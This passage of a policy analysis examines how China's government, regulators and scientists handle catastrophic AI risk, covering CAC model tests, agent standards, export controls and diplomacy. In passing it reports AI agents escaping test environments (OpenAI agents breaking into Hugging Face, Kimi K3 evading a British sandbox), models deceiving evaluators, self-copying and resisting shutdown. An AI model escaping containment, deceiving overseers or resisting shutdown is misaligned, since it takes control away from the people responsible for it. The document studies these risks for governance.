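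They also called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The Chinese term can mean something less than artificial general intelligence in the Western sense, and "exploring" doesn't commit anyone to a date. Even so, leaders who thought AGI might well kill everyone could easily have shown caution by leaving the phrase out.

The government's targets for adoption are much more precise. The State Council issued its AI Plus policy in August 2025 to spread AI through nearly every industry. In the Chinese text, the target is for more than 70 per cent of users to have adopted new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Local governments copy such numbers. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90 per cent target and adds one for the size of the city's AI industry.

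| Document | AI safety | Growth and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus policy, August 2025 | AI should be "secure and controllable"; guard against opaque models, invented facts and discrimination | Adoption above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Risk management over the whole life cycle; monitoring, warning and response | Chips, computing power, agents, paths to AGI |
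| Premier's work report, March 2026 | "Improving AI governance" | Faster adoption of agents; support for open-source models |
| Planning agency's report and press conference, March 2026 | Faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks | Projected industry output above 10 trillion yuan by 2030 |
| Chongqing's plan, July 2026 | Governance and regulation "basically" in place by 2030 | Adoption above 90% and a core industry above 250 billion yuan by 2030 |

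If an official in Chongqing misses the 90 per cent target, his superiors will notice. The goal of having a governance system "basically" in place is vaguer, so it is much harder to miss. Safety is difficult to measure, but the planners could have set, and did not set, a date by which developers must test every model above a certain size to see whether it can help with biological weapons.

The safety wording is new in some of these documents. The premier's annual report first mentioned AI governance in 2026, and the previous Five-Year Plan referred only briefly to AI safety technology. The industry minister also singled out safety at a press conference, saying that AI must "remain under the control of people". These additions give lower-level officials permission to work on safety, but little reason to put it ahead of their numerical targets.

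### What developers must do before a release

China's binding AI rules grew out of its controls on the internet. The first two AI regulations came after early 2020 and covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They required safety evaluations, but the aim was to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights, according to Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment history of the rules (2025).

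The interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended this approach to chatbots. Before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. A national standard describes the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state
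- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age
- commercial wrongdoing, such as copying protected work
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Testers then draw a sample, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

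These duties are binding, and companies take them seriously because they cannot launch a model without meeting them. But the required tests would probably miss a dangerous frontier model. A 90% pass rate is a reasonable standard for embarrassing remarks, but a terrorist may need only one correct answer about a pathogen. The tests also examine what a model says, not what it does. A model that answers every political question perfectly might still copy itself to another computer if given the tools.

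The timing of the assessment leaves another gap. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a powerful model and run it internally without filing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and a rule that applied only when a company launched a public service would have come too late to prevent that.

### Rules for agents

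The CAC and other agencies addressed some of these problems in their May 2026 guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, they asked developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They also called for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. A developer that followed this advice would be better able to stop a misbehaving frontier model, because controls that halt a faulty shopping agent could also halt a more dangerous one. But because these are only guidelines, they are much more useful to a conscientious company than to a regulator dealing with a reckless one.

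In July 2026 the national standards authority approved the drafting of a mandatory standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) describes it as the world's first compulsory national standard for agent safety. The CAC oversees it, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is one of three lead drafters. Once in force, the standard is supposed to give regulators a legal basis for testing agents and deciding which may enter the market.

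The article lists the dangers as leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and actions that depart from the user's intention. Risk, according to the article, has moved from what AI says to what AI does by itself. This focus on actions is a real change from the chatbot tests, and some of these faults would matter in a catastrophe. For example, alignment researchers fear a large-scale version of an agent obtaining permissions nobody gave it.

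However, the standard will cover agents offered to the public, so a developer's internal agents would again fall outside it. The article also promises "reasonable room" for innovation and mentions winning influence over international rules. The drafters have not published the tests that would determine whether the standard could stop a dangerous model. One such test could require a developer to prove that an agent stops when told to, even halfway through a task it has been strongly instructed to finish.

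### The missing AI law

China has no general AI law. The government once planned to send a draft to the legislature's standing committee, and scholars responded by publishing model laws. Later plans used vaguer wording. AI Safety in China recounts that Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, argued that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. She thought AI needed changes throughout the legal system, such as to road traffic law, more than it needed a single statute.

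The legislature took that approach when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The new clause on AI endorses safety work but creates no new legal duties.

Officials repeatedly promised faster work on AI legislation in 2026. The justice minister made the promise in March, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported the same intention in July, and a foreign ministry official repeated it at the United Nations in August. Around the same time, China signed the G20's Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific laws, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again promised faster work on a comprehensive law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that no such law yet existed.

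Wang Ruomeng gave more detail than the others. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, he described safety standards covering a model from development to operation, and said developers must disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and supervised trials in which they could make mistakes. If the standards really covered development, they could apply to a dangerous model before its release, which the present rules cannot do. In the same remarks, he promised to keep encouraging open AI.

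### Kimi K3 and the case for openness

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published its weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking of how well models build the visible parts of websites, a first for a Chinese model. The editors of DigiChina's forum thought the timing of the release looked coordinated.

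The release is informative because officials had just been discussing the opposite policy. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. K3 came out anyway, and Xi praised open source the next morning. If the leaders had been very worried about what foreigners or criminals might do with such a model, this was the moment to ask Moonshot to wait. (They may not have known how capable it was. A ranking for web design would not have told them, and K3 got around the British test restrictions only in August.)

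Beijing has good reasons, unrelated to safety, to like open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on the high prices of American models. Openness also suits developers who lack chips, since users run the models on their own machines. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that openness helps China spread its technical standards to developing countries.

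By August, though, Chinese officials were signalling a "tiered" approach. Most models could stay open, while the most advanced would face security reviews and the most sensitive would stay in China. On a podcast, Trivium China said the government was trying to balance cybersecurity, controllability and the competitiveness of Chinese models.

### The proposed export controls

The Commerce Ministry and the science ministry set out the tiers on 16 October, when they proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately. The bans and licences were still only a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared.

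A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions. The first is training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold American rules have also used. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached it, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much. The second is having at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had, including K3. The third is ranking in the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use or safety.

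The ministry's spokesperson gave safety as the reason, citing the need to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Part of the list fits this reason well. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that the ministries would ban outright the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments and copying itself, a capability few governments have written into a trade rule.

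Much of the rest fits better with protecting valuable technology. The list includes chip designs, solar cells and translation systems for China's minority languages. A model could fall under export controls just for ranking high on *safety*, which makes sense if the government is guarding know-how but very little sense if it is guarding against danger. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who spoke of stopping core technologies from leaving the country.

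The exemptions support the same conclusion. The controls don't cover technology that a company has already published, which, as ChinaTalk noticed, gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. A ministry afraid of open release is unlikely to have created that incentive. Open-source releases that need a licence could get one automatically, perhaps at once. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models online without a licence. That exemption fits both explanations, because online access protects the weights from copying and lets the developer keep its safeguards in place.

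Rivalry with the United States may also have played a part. On 12 June Washington had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) discusses the July talks alongside that decision and notes that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Chinese officials could have worried about misuse, or simply concluded that they now had something worth withholding. In the same talks they considered making the theft of model technology a national security offence and restricting the funding of AI start-ups, which seems to fit the second explanation better.

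The proposed export ban would also let a Chinese company build an agent that copies itself and run it in Beijing, as long as the company did not send the technology abroad. This is a serious weakness for anyone who fears loss of control, because export rules would not stop an AI that had escaped human control from spreading across borders. The ban makes much more sense as a measure against foreign criminals and terrorists.

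Even so, Colville argues that the ministries have gained leverage they could later use to delay, block or redirect the release of China's best open models. Whatever their motives, they now have a register of what companies plan to send abroad, and a licensing system would let them refuse permission.

### Money and restraint

China seems to have published no total for public spending on AI safety research, let alone on catastrophic risks, so nobody can calculate what share of its AI budget goes to safety. Figures for AI development are easier to find, but they measure different things. The 10 trillion yuan that the planning agency expects by 2030 is output rather than spending. Chinese companies working on robots and other "embodied" AI raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, but only some of that may come from the state. According to Lawfare, Beijing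 hands out vouchers for computing power, and other cities compete to subsidise AI developers.

A Carnegie Endowment study of June 2025 describes heavy Chinese investment in AI alongside more concrete discussion of catastrophic risks. There is little doubt, then, that China spends more on developing AI than on making it safe, but the size of the gap is unknown, and some safety work is paid for from general budgets that don't list it separately. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab is among the country's most prolific publishers of safety research, while Sheehan found in 2024 that leading Chinese companies published relatively little. Public money may therefore fund much of China's safety research.

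In 2023 two of China's most respected experts, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy adviser Xue Lan, joined foreign colleagues in asking large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. None of the Chinese rules described here sets a minimum share.

There is also no publicly known case in which Beijing delayed or blocked a model because it might cause a catastrophe. Chinese officials do impose heavy losses on AI companies for other reasons. After Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, they reviewed the deal and forced its reversal to protect Chinese technology from a foreign owner.

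No Chinese model is known to have been blocked, but this is limited evidence that China's leaders don't take catastrophic risk seriously. Chinese developers only recently came close to the frontier, and a regulator could ask a company to delay a release without telling anyone. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 had come out in stages, and in October that Kimi's help with cyberattacks had been curbed. Officials may have encouraged these steps, but there is no public sign that they ordered them.

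### Low priority or machinery in waiting

Someone could read these rules as proof that extreme risk ranks low. Chinese regulators showed in 2023 that they could write a demanding test for political speech, with thousands of questions and a pass mark. They have not made anything comparable compulsory for biological weapons or for models that resist shutdown. Xiaomeng Lu noted in DigiChina's forum that China still focused on the safety of applications and placed few requirements on the underlying models.

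The more hopeful reading is that China has built a regulatory system it could quickly apply to extreme risks. Companies already file their models, run the required tests and wait for permission. Sheehan suggested in 2024 that regulators could add the evaluations that Chinese safety laboratories were developing. Regulators have moved quickly before. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry started its register on the day it announced the draft controls, which ChinaTalk says had not happened with any earlier revision of the list.

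Both readings can be right, because one is about what the leaders want now and the other is about what they could do. But the second makes the first more convincing, because if new tests would be quick and easy to add, missing institutions can't explain why China hasn't added them. The best excuse is that Chinese models became dangerous enough to need such tests only in 2026, and it will get weaker with every release like K3.

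The system also controls only what companies offer to the public, and new questions would not change that. A model that deceives its makers could do harm during training or internal use. To deal with that, regulators would need the power to enter a laboratory and halt its work. Wang Ruomeng's standards for development might give them that power, or might only call for better record-keeping by companies.

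## Scientific advisers and security officials

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of AI systems that might threaten human survival. According to Concordia AI, he would attach strict conditions to this power, and he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law.

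### How advice reaches the leaders

Experts advise China's leaders most visibly by lecturing at Politburo study sessions, but only two of these sessions have been about AI. Experts more often advise through committees. Many of these experts are academicians, lifetime members of the national academies of science or engineering. One academician, Zhao Chunjiang, sits on the committee that advises the government on AI strategy. In June 2026 he called for five layers of technical defence around AI systems, Guangming Online reported. Executives can speak through the national political advisory conference, which meets each March. One member, Qi Xiangdong, chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin. He told the industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) that AI needs "guardrails" against hackers.

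Some ministries have their own think tanks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology works for the industry ministry. Western analysts have long linked the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations to the Ministry of State Security.

Universities and think tanks also send officials short confidential reports, and a leader who finds one useful may write instructions on it. Outsiders almost never see these documents, so a scientist may have influenced the Politburo without any public link to it, and an impressive title doesn't show that a scientist had influence.

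In September 2021 a committee advising the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan noticed that Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words two years later, and Xi used them again in Shanghai in 2026. This is one of the clearest public signs that an adviser's wording reached Xi, though his drafters could have found so simple a phrase elsewhere.

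### Four experts who warn of catastrophe

| Expert | Warning | Known access to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, computer scientist, Tsinghua University | Humanity will be "eliminated" if it does nothing about AI | A public letter of praise from Xi in 2024 |
| Xue Lan, policy scholar, Tsinghua University | Humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI | Outside adviser to the State Council; chaired the science ministry's committee |
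| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI could cause human extinction | Member of the same committee; runs an institute under the Beijing government |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Lab | Safety research lags dangerously behind capabilities | Heads a state-backed laboratory; chairs TC260's working group on AI safety |

Yao is the bluntest of the four. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and many founders of Chinese AI companies took his selective undergraduate course. At the World AI Conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). But Xi's letter praised Yao's scientific work, so it does not show that Xi shares his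 fears.

Xue is less famous but probably has more regular contact with policymakers. Zeng has taken his warnings abroad, including to the United Nations Security Council. Zhou came to the subject later, after more than a decade at IBM and a period running AI at the retailer JD.com. He argues for a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate.

Zhou has put resources behind his argument. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits his laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. It rates the laboratory's project to build models that are safe by design less highly, because the main paper describes a training process that is not obviously different from the usual one.

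Logogram argues that, despite what foreigners sometimes suspect, the scientists it studied are unlikely to have meant their warnings for a foreign audience. Most of their remarks were in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. It adds that experts avoid contradicting the Party but have considerable freedom when the leaders have not settled on a view. Some experts may still want to look like far-sighted members of a global elite, but that motive is more plausible for someone who signs one letter than for Yao, who has kept returning to the subject since about 2020.

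### Colleagues with other worries

Other prominent scientists think the danger is further off, or put development first. Gao Wen, who gave the Politburo's first lecture on AI in 2018, wrote with Huang Tiejun and five others in 2021 that an AI able to keep improving itself would produce a catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. By July 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility. The two views are compatible, since a catastrophe can be far off and still be certain without precautions, but a leader who heard only the second view would feel little urgency.

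Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects AGI around 2045. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said developers should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. Logogram points out that his academy has produced little safety research.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, worries more about the present. In 2022 he said that people had "already lost control" of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. By this he meant that the systems were unreliable and hard to explain. He dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. (He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he gains when customers worry about the systems they already have.)

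Some officials put development first without denying the risks. Li (2025) reports in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* that Wu Dong, chief engineer of the CAC, said at a forum on frontier models in November 2025 that China would continue to prioritise AI development during the new Five-Year Plan.

In 2024 The Economist described China's elite as divided over AI, which fits these differences. But many of these people disagree about timing and emphasis rather than about whether advanced AI could be dangerous.

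### Signatures and lectures

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. After the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could, within a year, acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

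A scientist who signs such a statement does not commit the government to anything, and even a company chief may not commit his company to much. In March 2024 Zhang Peng, who ran the developer Zhipu, signed a statement in Beijing on lines that AI development should not cross. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has since named superintelligence as its goal. This goal does not strictly break the agreement, but few people who saw his signature as a sign of caution would have predicted it.

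A Politburo lecturer has much less freedom, because Party staff choose him and help prepare his text. His lecture is therefore poor evidence of his private opinions. It would be excellent evidence of what the leaders have heard, but outsiders cannot read it.

None of the four experts in the table gave either of the Politburo's lectures on AI. The clearest public case of direct access is that of a developer, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. He met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of releasing the R1 model in January 2025.

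The planners of the April 2025 Politburo session chose Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision, as the lecturer. They could have invited Yao, who was more famous and whom Xi had praised the year before. Yao would have been the obvious choice to present the strongest case for alarm, so the planners probably did not want the Politburo to hear that case. Their choice does not show that they wanted to keep the subject out, however. Most senior Chinese AI scientists are not known for predicting extinction, so planners who gave the matter no thought would usually have chosen someone like Zheng. Even worried planners might have preferred a generalist for a two-hour meeting that also had to cover chips, industry and education.

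Yu Xiaohui, who lectured the Politburo in January 2026 at the session where Xi spoke of technology going out of control, may be more revealing. According to Concordia AI, Yu had previously stressed in public the importance of AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. So the Politburo heard from someone who knew at least part of the debate about catastrophe, although the session was about future industries. His academy's safety report two months earlier had left out those weapons risks.

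### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

The people most worried about catastrophe have had one clear institutional success. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese experts wanted one too, and said so publicly at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. The Central Committee's call for oversight of AI safety the following month encouraged them. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become China's institute, and some put up websites that claimed to represent one. In September Zeng showed the United Nations a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

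The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of the two coordinates the semiconductor industry's association and has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development interests.

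Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, said that the association had government support. She did not say which part of the government, and Singer and colleagues could only suggest that it might be the state planning agency. The association's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

At the launch, the organisers proposed agreeing in advance on when an AI system would count as a possible catastrophe, so that others could be warned in time. They also wanted countries to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. But Fu used a newspaper article about the launch to defend open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who had warned that publishing ever more powerful models could end in catastrophe.

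By June 2025 the association mainly represented China in discussions abroad and had no visible role in testing Chinese models. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The Chinese association's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts involved seemed genuinely concerned, but that the government probably backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. This is a sensible reading, since the association has respected people to send to meetings but no staff to test models. A government that wanted protection from dangerous models would have provided that staff. The motives can change, though, because the association also gives Yao, Xue and Fu more standing at home. Singer and colleagues thought it might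 already be influencing the leadership.

Its members have since done relevant work under their own institutions' names. In November 2025 the industry ministry's academy published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Non-experts obtained working attack code in about a third of attempts, and the academy rated two models high-risk. Fu's centre met the Brookings Institution in Munich in February 2026 to discuss how terrorists and criminals could misuse AI, and Tsinghua CISS published a volume on the subject the next month. This work is useful, but the members could have done it without the association, and none of it required a developer to change a model.

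### A proposal that stayed in the side rooms

The CAC organises the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen each November. At the 2025 meeting, one of the conference's expert programmes released an AI safety report led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The roughly 40 experts who contributed warned of AI-assisted attacks with weapons of mass destruction and of losing control of AI as it approaches superintelligence, and thought that "even human survival" could be at stake.

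They wanted countries to agree on which risks are intolerable, share testing tools and warn one another. They also proposed an emergency procedure for catastrophic risks that would let governments suspend dangerous experiments and stop companies from offering a model.

Senior officials did discuss AI safety in Wuzhen. China Daily (2025) reported that at a session on internet law, a vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, said that AI must not deviate from the direction of human civilisation, and officials called for legal "red lines". But the official readouts of the opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not cover its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts were driving the discussion of extreme risks at the conference and that top political leaders had not yet taken it up.

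The conference's link with the CAC makes it likely that someone at the regulator read the report, but it does not show that any Politburo member agreed with it. The experts were foreign as well as Chinese, and the CAC could host their report without adopting any of it.

Eight months later, Xi asked in Shanghai for early warning, emergency response and measures against loss of control, and Xinhua devoted a whole commentary to that part of his speech. The dates don't support crediting the Wuzhen report for this, because Xi had already asked for warning and response systems in April 2025, seven months before the report, and TC260 had adopted "preventing loss of control" that September. The experts may have been developing ideas that officials already accepted.

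Their most distinctive proposal was the power to stop experiments and withdraw models, which Xi did not mention in Shanghai. It would also burden companies the most, because they might have to abandon months of work.

### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his article on AI in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Infobae, called it the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees the technology's security risks. Chen's ministry has real power over companies and citizens.

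| Chen's risk | His examples | Could it be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and bots that spread rumours | Not by the usual definition |
| Cyberattacks | Models that find flaws and link them into an attack | Yes, if an attack disabled essential services for long |
| Spying and leaks | Chinese users who give data to foreign AI products | Only indirectly, for example through stolen weapons secrets |
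| Technological monopoly | Export controls and closed models | No |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, outdated laws | Only if people permanently lost control of major decisions |
| Warfare | AI targeting in the American and Israeli war with Iran | Yes, if it led to a much larger war |

Loss of control is not one of the six. The closest the Chinese text comes is a complaint about open-source agents such as the popular "lobster" tool, but Chen's worry there is that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions an agent has on a user's device.

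He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase of cyberattacks in which AI conducts both attack and defence fully automatically. He thought this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

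Chen's proposals suit a competition between states. He asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to supervise AI, earlier warnings, new laws, and more research on chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In Cowhig's translation (2026), he summarises Xi's policy as treating innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports that he did not mention the appeals by Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development.

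Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing was approaching AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian task. That describes Chen's article fairly, but Beijing as a whole less well. The next day TC260, which works under the regulator whose magazine had printed Chen's article, published its warnings about models that deceive evaluators and refuse instructions.

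Chen's concern also has more backers than concern about loss of control. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhou, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and then promoted his own firm's answer to it. In the same month, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations wrote in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) that Mythos could concentrate power in a few technology giants and sharpen geopolitical competition. Fear of American models can bring security firms customers, chipmakers subsidies and the ministry more authority. It is much harder to win support for the restraint that fear of losing control of Chinese models encourages.

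### When the attacker has no master

In the attack that Chen fears, a foreign agency tells an AI to break into a Chinese power company, and the AI obeys. In a loss of control, the AI does something that nobody with authority over it wants. Better Chinese chips and models might help against the foreign agency, since defenders could find and repair flaws sooner. But better technology would not make a disobedient Chinese model obey, and if it sped up the model's development, it might leave less time for testing.

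But both dangers depend on the same skills. An agent that can find an unknown flaw and turn it into an attack can do so for a spy, or to get out of its own test environment. OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face then investigated the break-in with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, The Straits Times reports. A Chinese official could take the incident as evidence both that American AI is dangerous and that open Chinese AI is a good defence. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment in August, so a ministry that watched only foreign models would miss part of the danger.

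Defending against enemies can also weaken human control. TC260 wants a person to approve an agent's risky actions. If attacks become automatic, a network's defenders may decide that approval takes too long and let their own AI act alone. This would make China safer from foreign hackers but more exposed to mistakes by its own systems.

An escaped agent might also look like a foreign attack. Suppose an American model left its test environment and shut down part of a Chinese city's electricity supply. Chen's ministry would see American software attacking critical infrastructure, which is what he warned about, and might not believe an American company that called it an accident. So even officials who never expected to lose control of their own AI would have a reason to want early warning when someone else lost control of theirs.

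## What China tells other governments

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By then Chinese officials had been telling foreigners for three years that AI must remain under human control. These statements are easy to find because China publishes most of them in English. But each had a foreign audience that China wanted to influence, so it helps to ask what China bound itself to do and why a government that did not fear AI might have said the same thing.

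### Warnings from New York to Davos

One of the bluntest warnings came from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, at a Security Council meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. MIRI's memo quotes him as saying that countries must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and make sure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". He also wanted to rule out "autonomous machine killing". Zhang was more specific than Xi has been in public, since engineers can build a stop button and inspectors can test it. But he was describing what the international community should do, and his remarks did not require any Chinese company or ministry to act.

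In November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a text that other governments had helped to write. It mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. That makes it hard for Chinese officials to claim later that nobody had raised the possibility with them, though signing created no new duties.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists the CAC, the planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the Party's foreign affairs office among the Chinese participants. These bodies are well placed to carry out an agreement on civilian AI, but the published list includes no military body. Each side explained how it saw the risks. The Chinese side also protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

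The most senior of these early speakers was Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee. At Davos on 21 January 2025, he said that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He said AI could be Ali Baba's treasure cave or Pandora's box. The only action he offered was for China to join discussions of "robust rules" under the United Nations. Donald Trump had returned to office the day before, American companies were ahead, and Washington was using export controls to keep them there, so a Chinese leader had good reason to dislike the race even if he thought AI was harmless.

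### Who decides to launch

Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower promise two months earlier, when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before.

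Unlike the other early statements, this one rules out a particular act, and both governments published it. But Xi probably gave up very little by agreeing to it. He heads the military and has centralized authority under himself, so he probably never wanted a machine to make that decision for him. The strongest sign of any concession is that American officials had pressed China for months to discuss nuclear weapons at all, and official talks on them had stalled.

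The promise also leaves out much of the danger. Suppose an AI early-warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack and warns a general that he has eight minutes to respond. If the leaders then order a strike, humans will have made the decision, as Xi and Biden promised, but because of a machine's error. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 500, many of them at higher readiness. That would leave less time to check such a warning. The two leaders also called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, which could cover early-warning systems but is too vague to restrict them.

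### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international AI organisation in July 2025. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's keynote. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai.

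Setting up an international body takes more work than giving a speech, and the host usually pays much of the cost. But China gains influence in return, which it would want whether or not its leaders feared catastrophic AI risk. The organisation gives poorer countries a seat in discussions that American and European governments have dominated, and Chinese companies a friendly place to offer their technology. It is unlikely to restrain the leading American developers, because Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

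So the organisation is weak evidence that China fears a catastrophe. It would be much stronger evidence if China used it to accept something unwelcome, such as foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories.

### Two replies in two days

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they agreed. Amodei also wrote that he did not want China to speed up while the United States slowed down, since China might then overtake the United States in some fields and endanger American security, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026).

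Reporters asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about this on 14 September. Some English-language reports summarised his answer as a complaint about "fearmongering". His Chinese phrase was 各种威胁叙事, "threat narratives of all kinds", which he mentioned alongside confrontation and malicious competition. Amodei had described both AI and China as threats, and Guo may have resented the claim about China more. In the headline of its Chinese report, Xinhua narrowed the phrase to "AI threat narratives".

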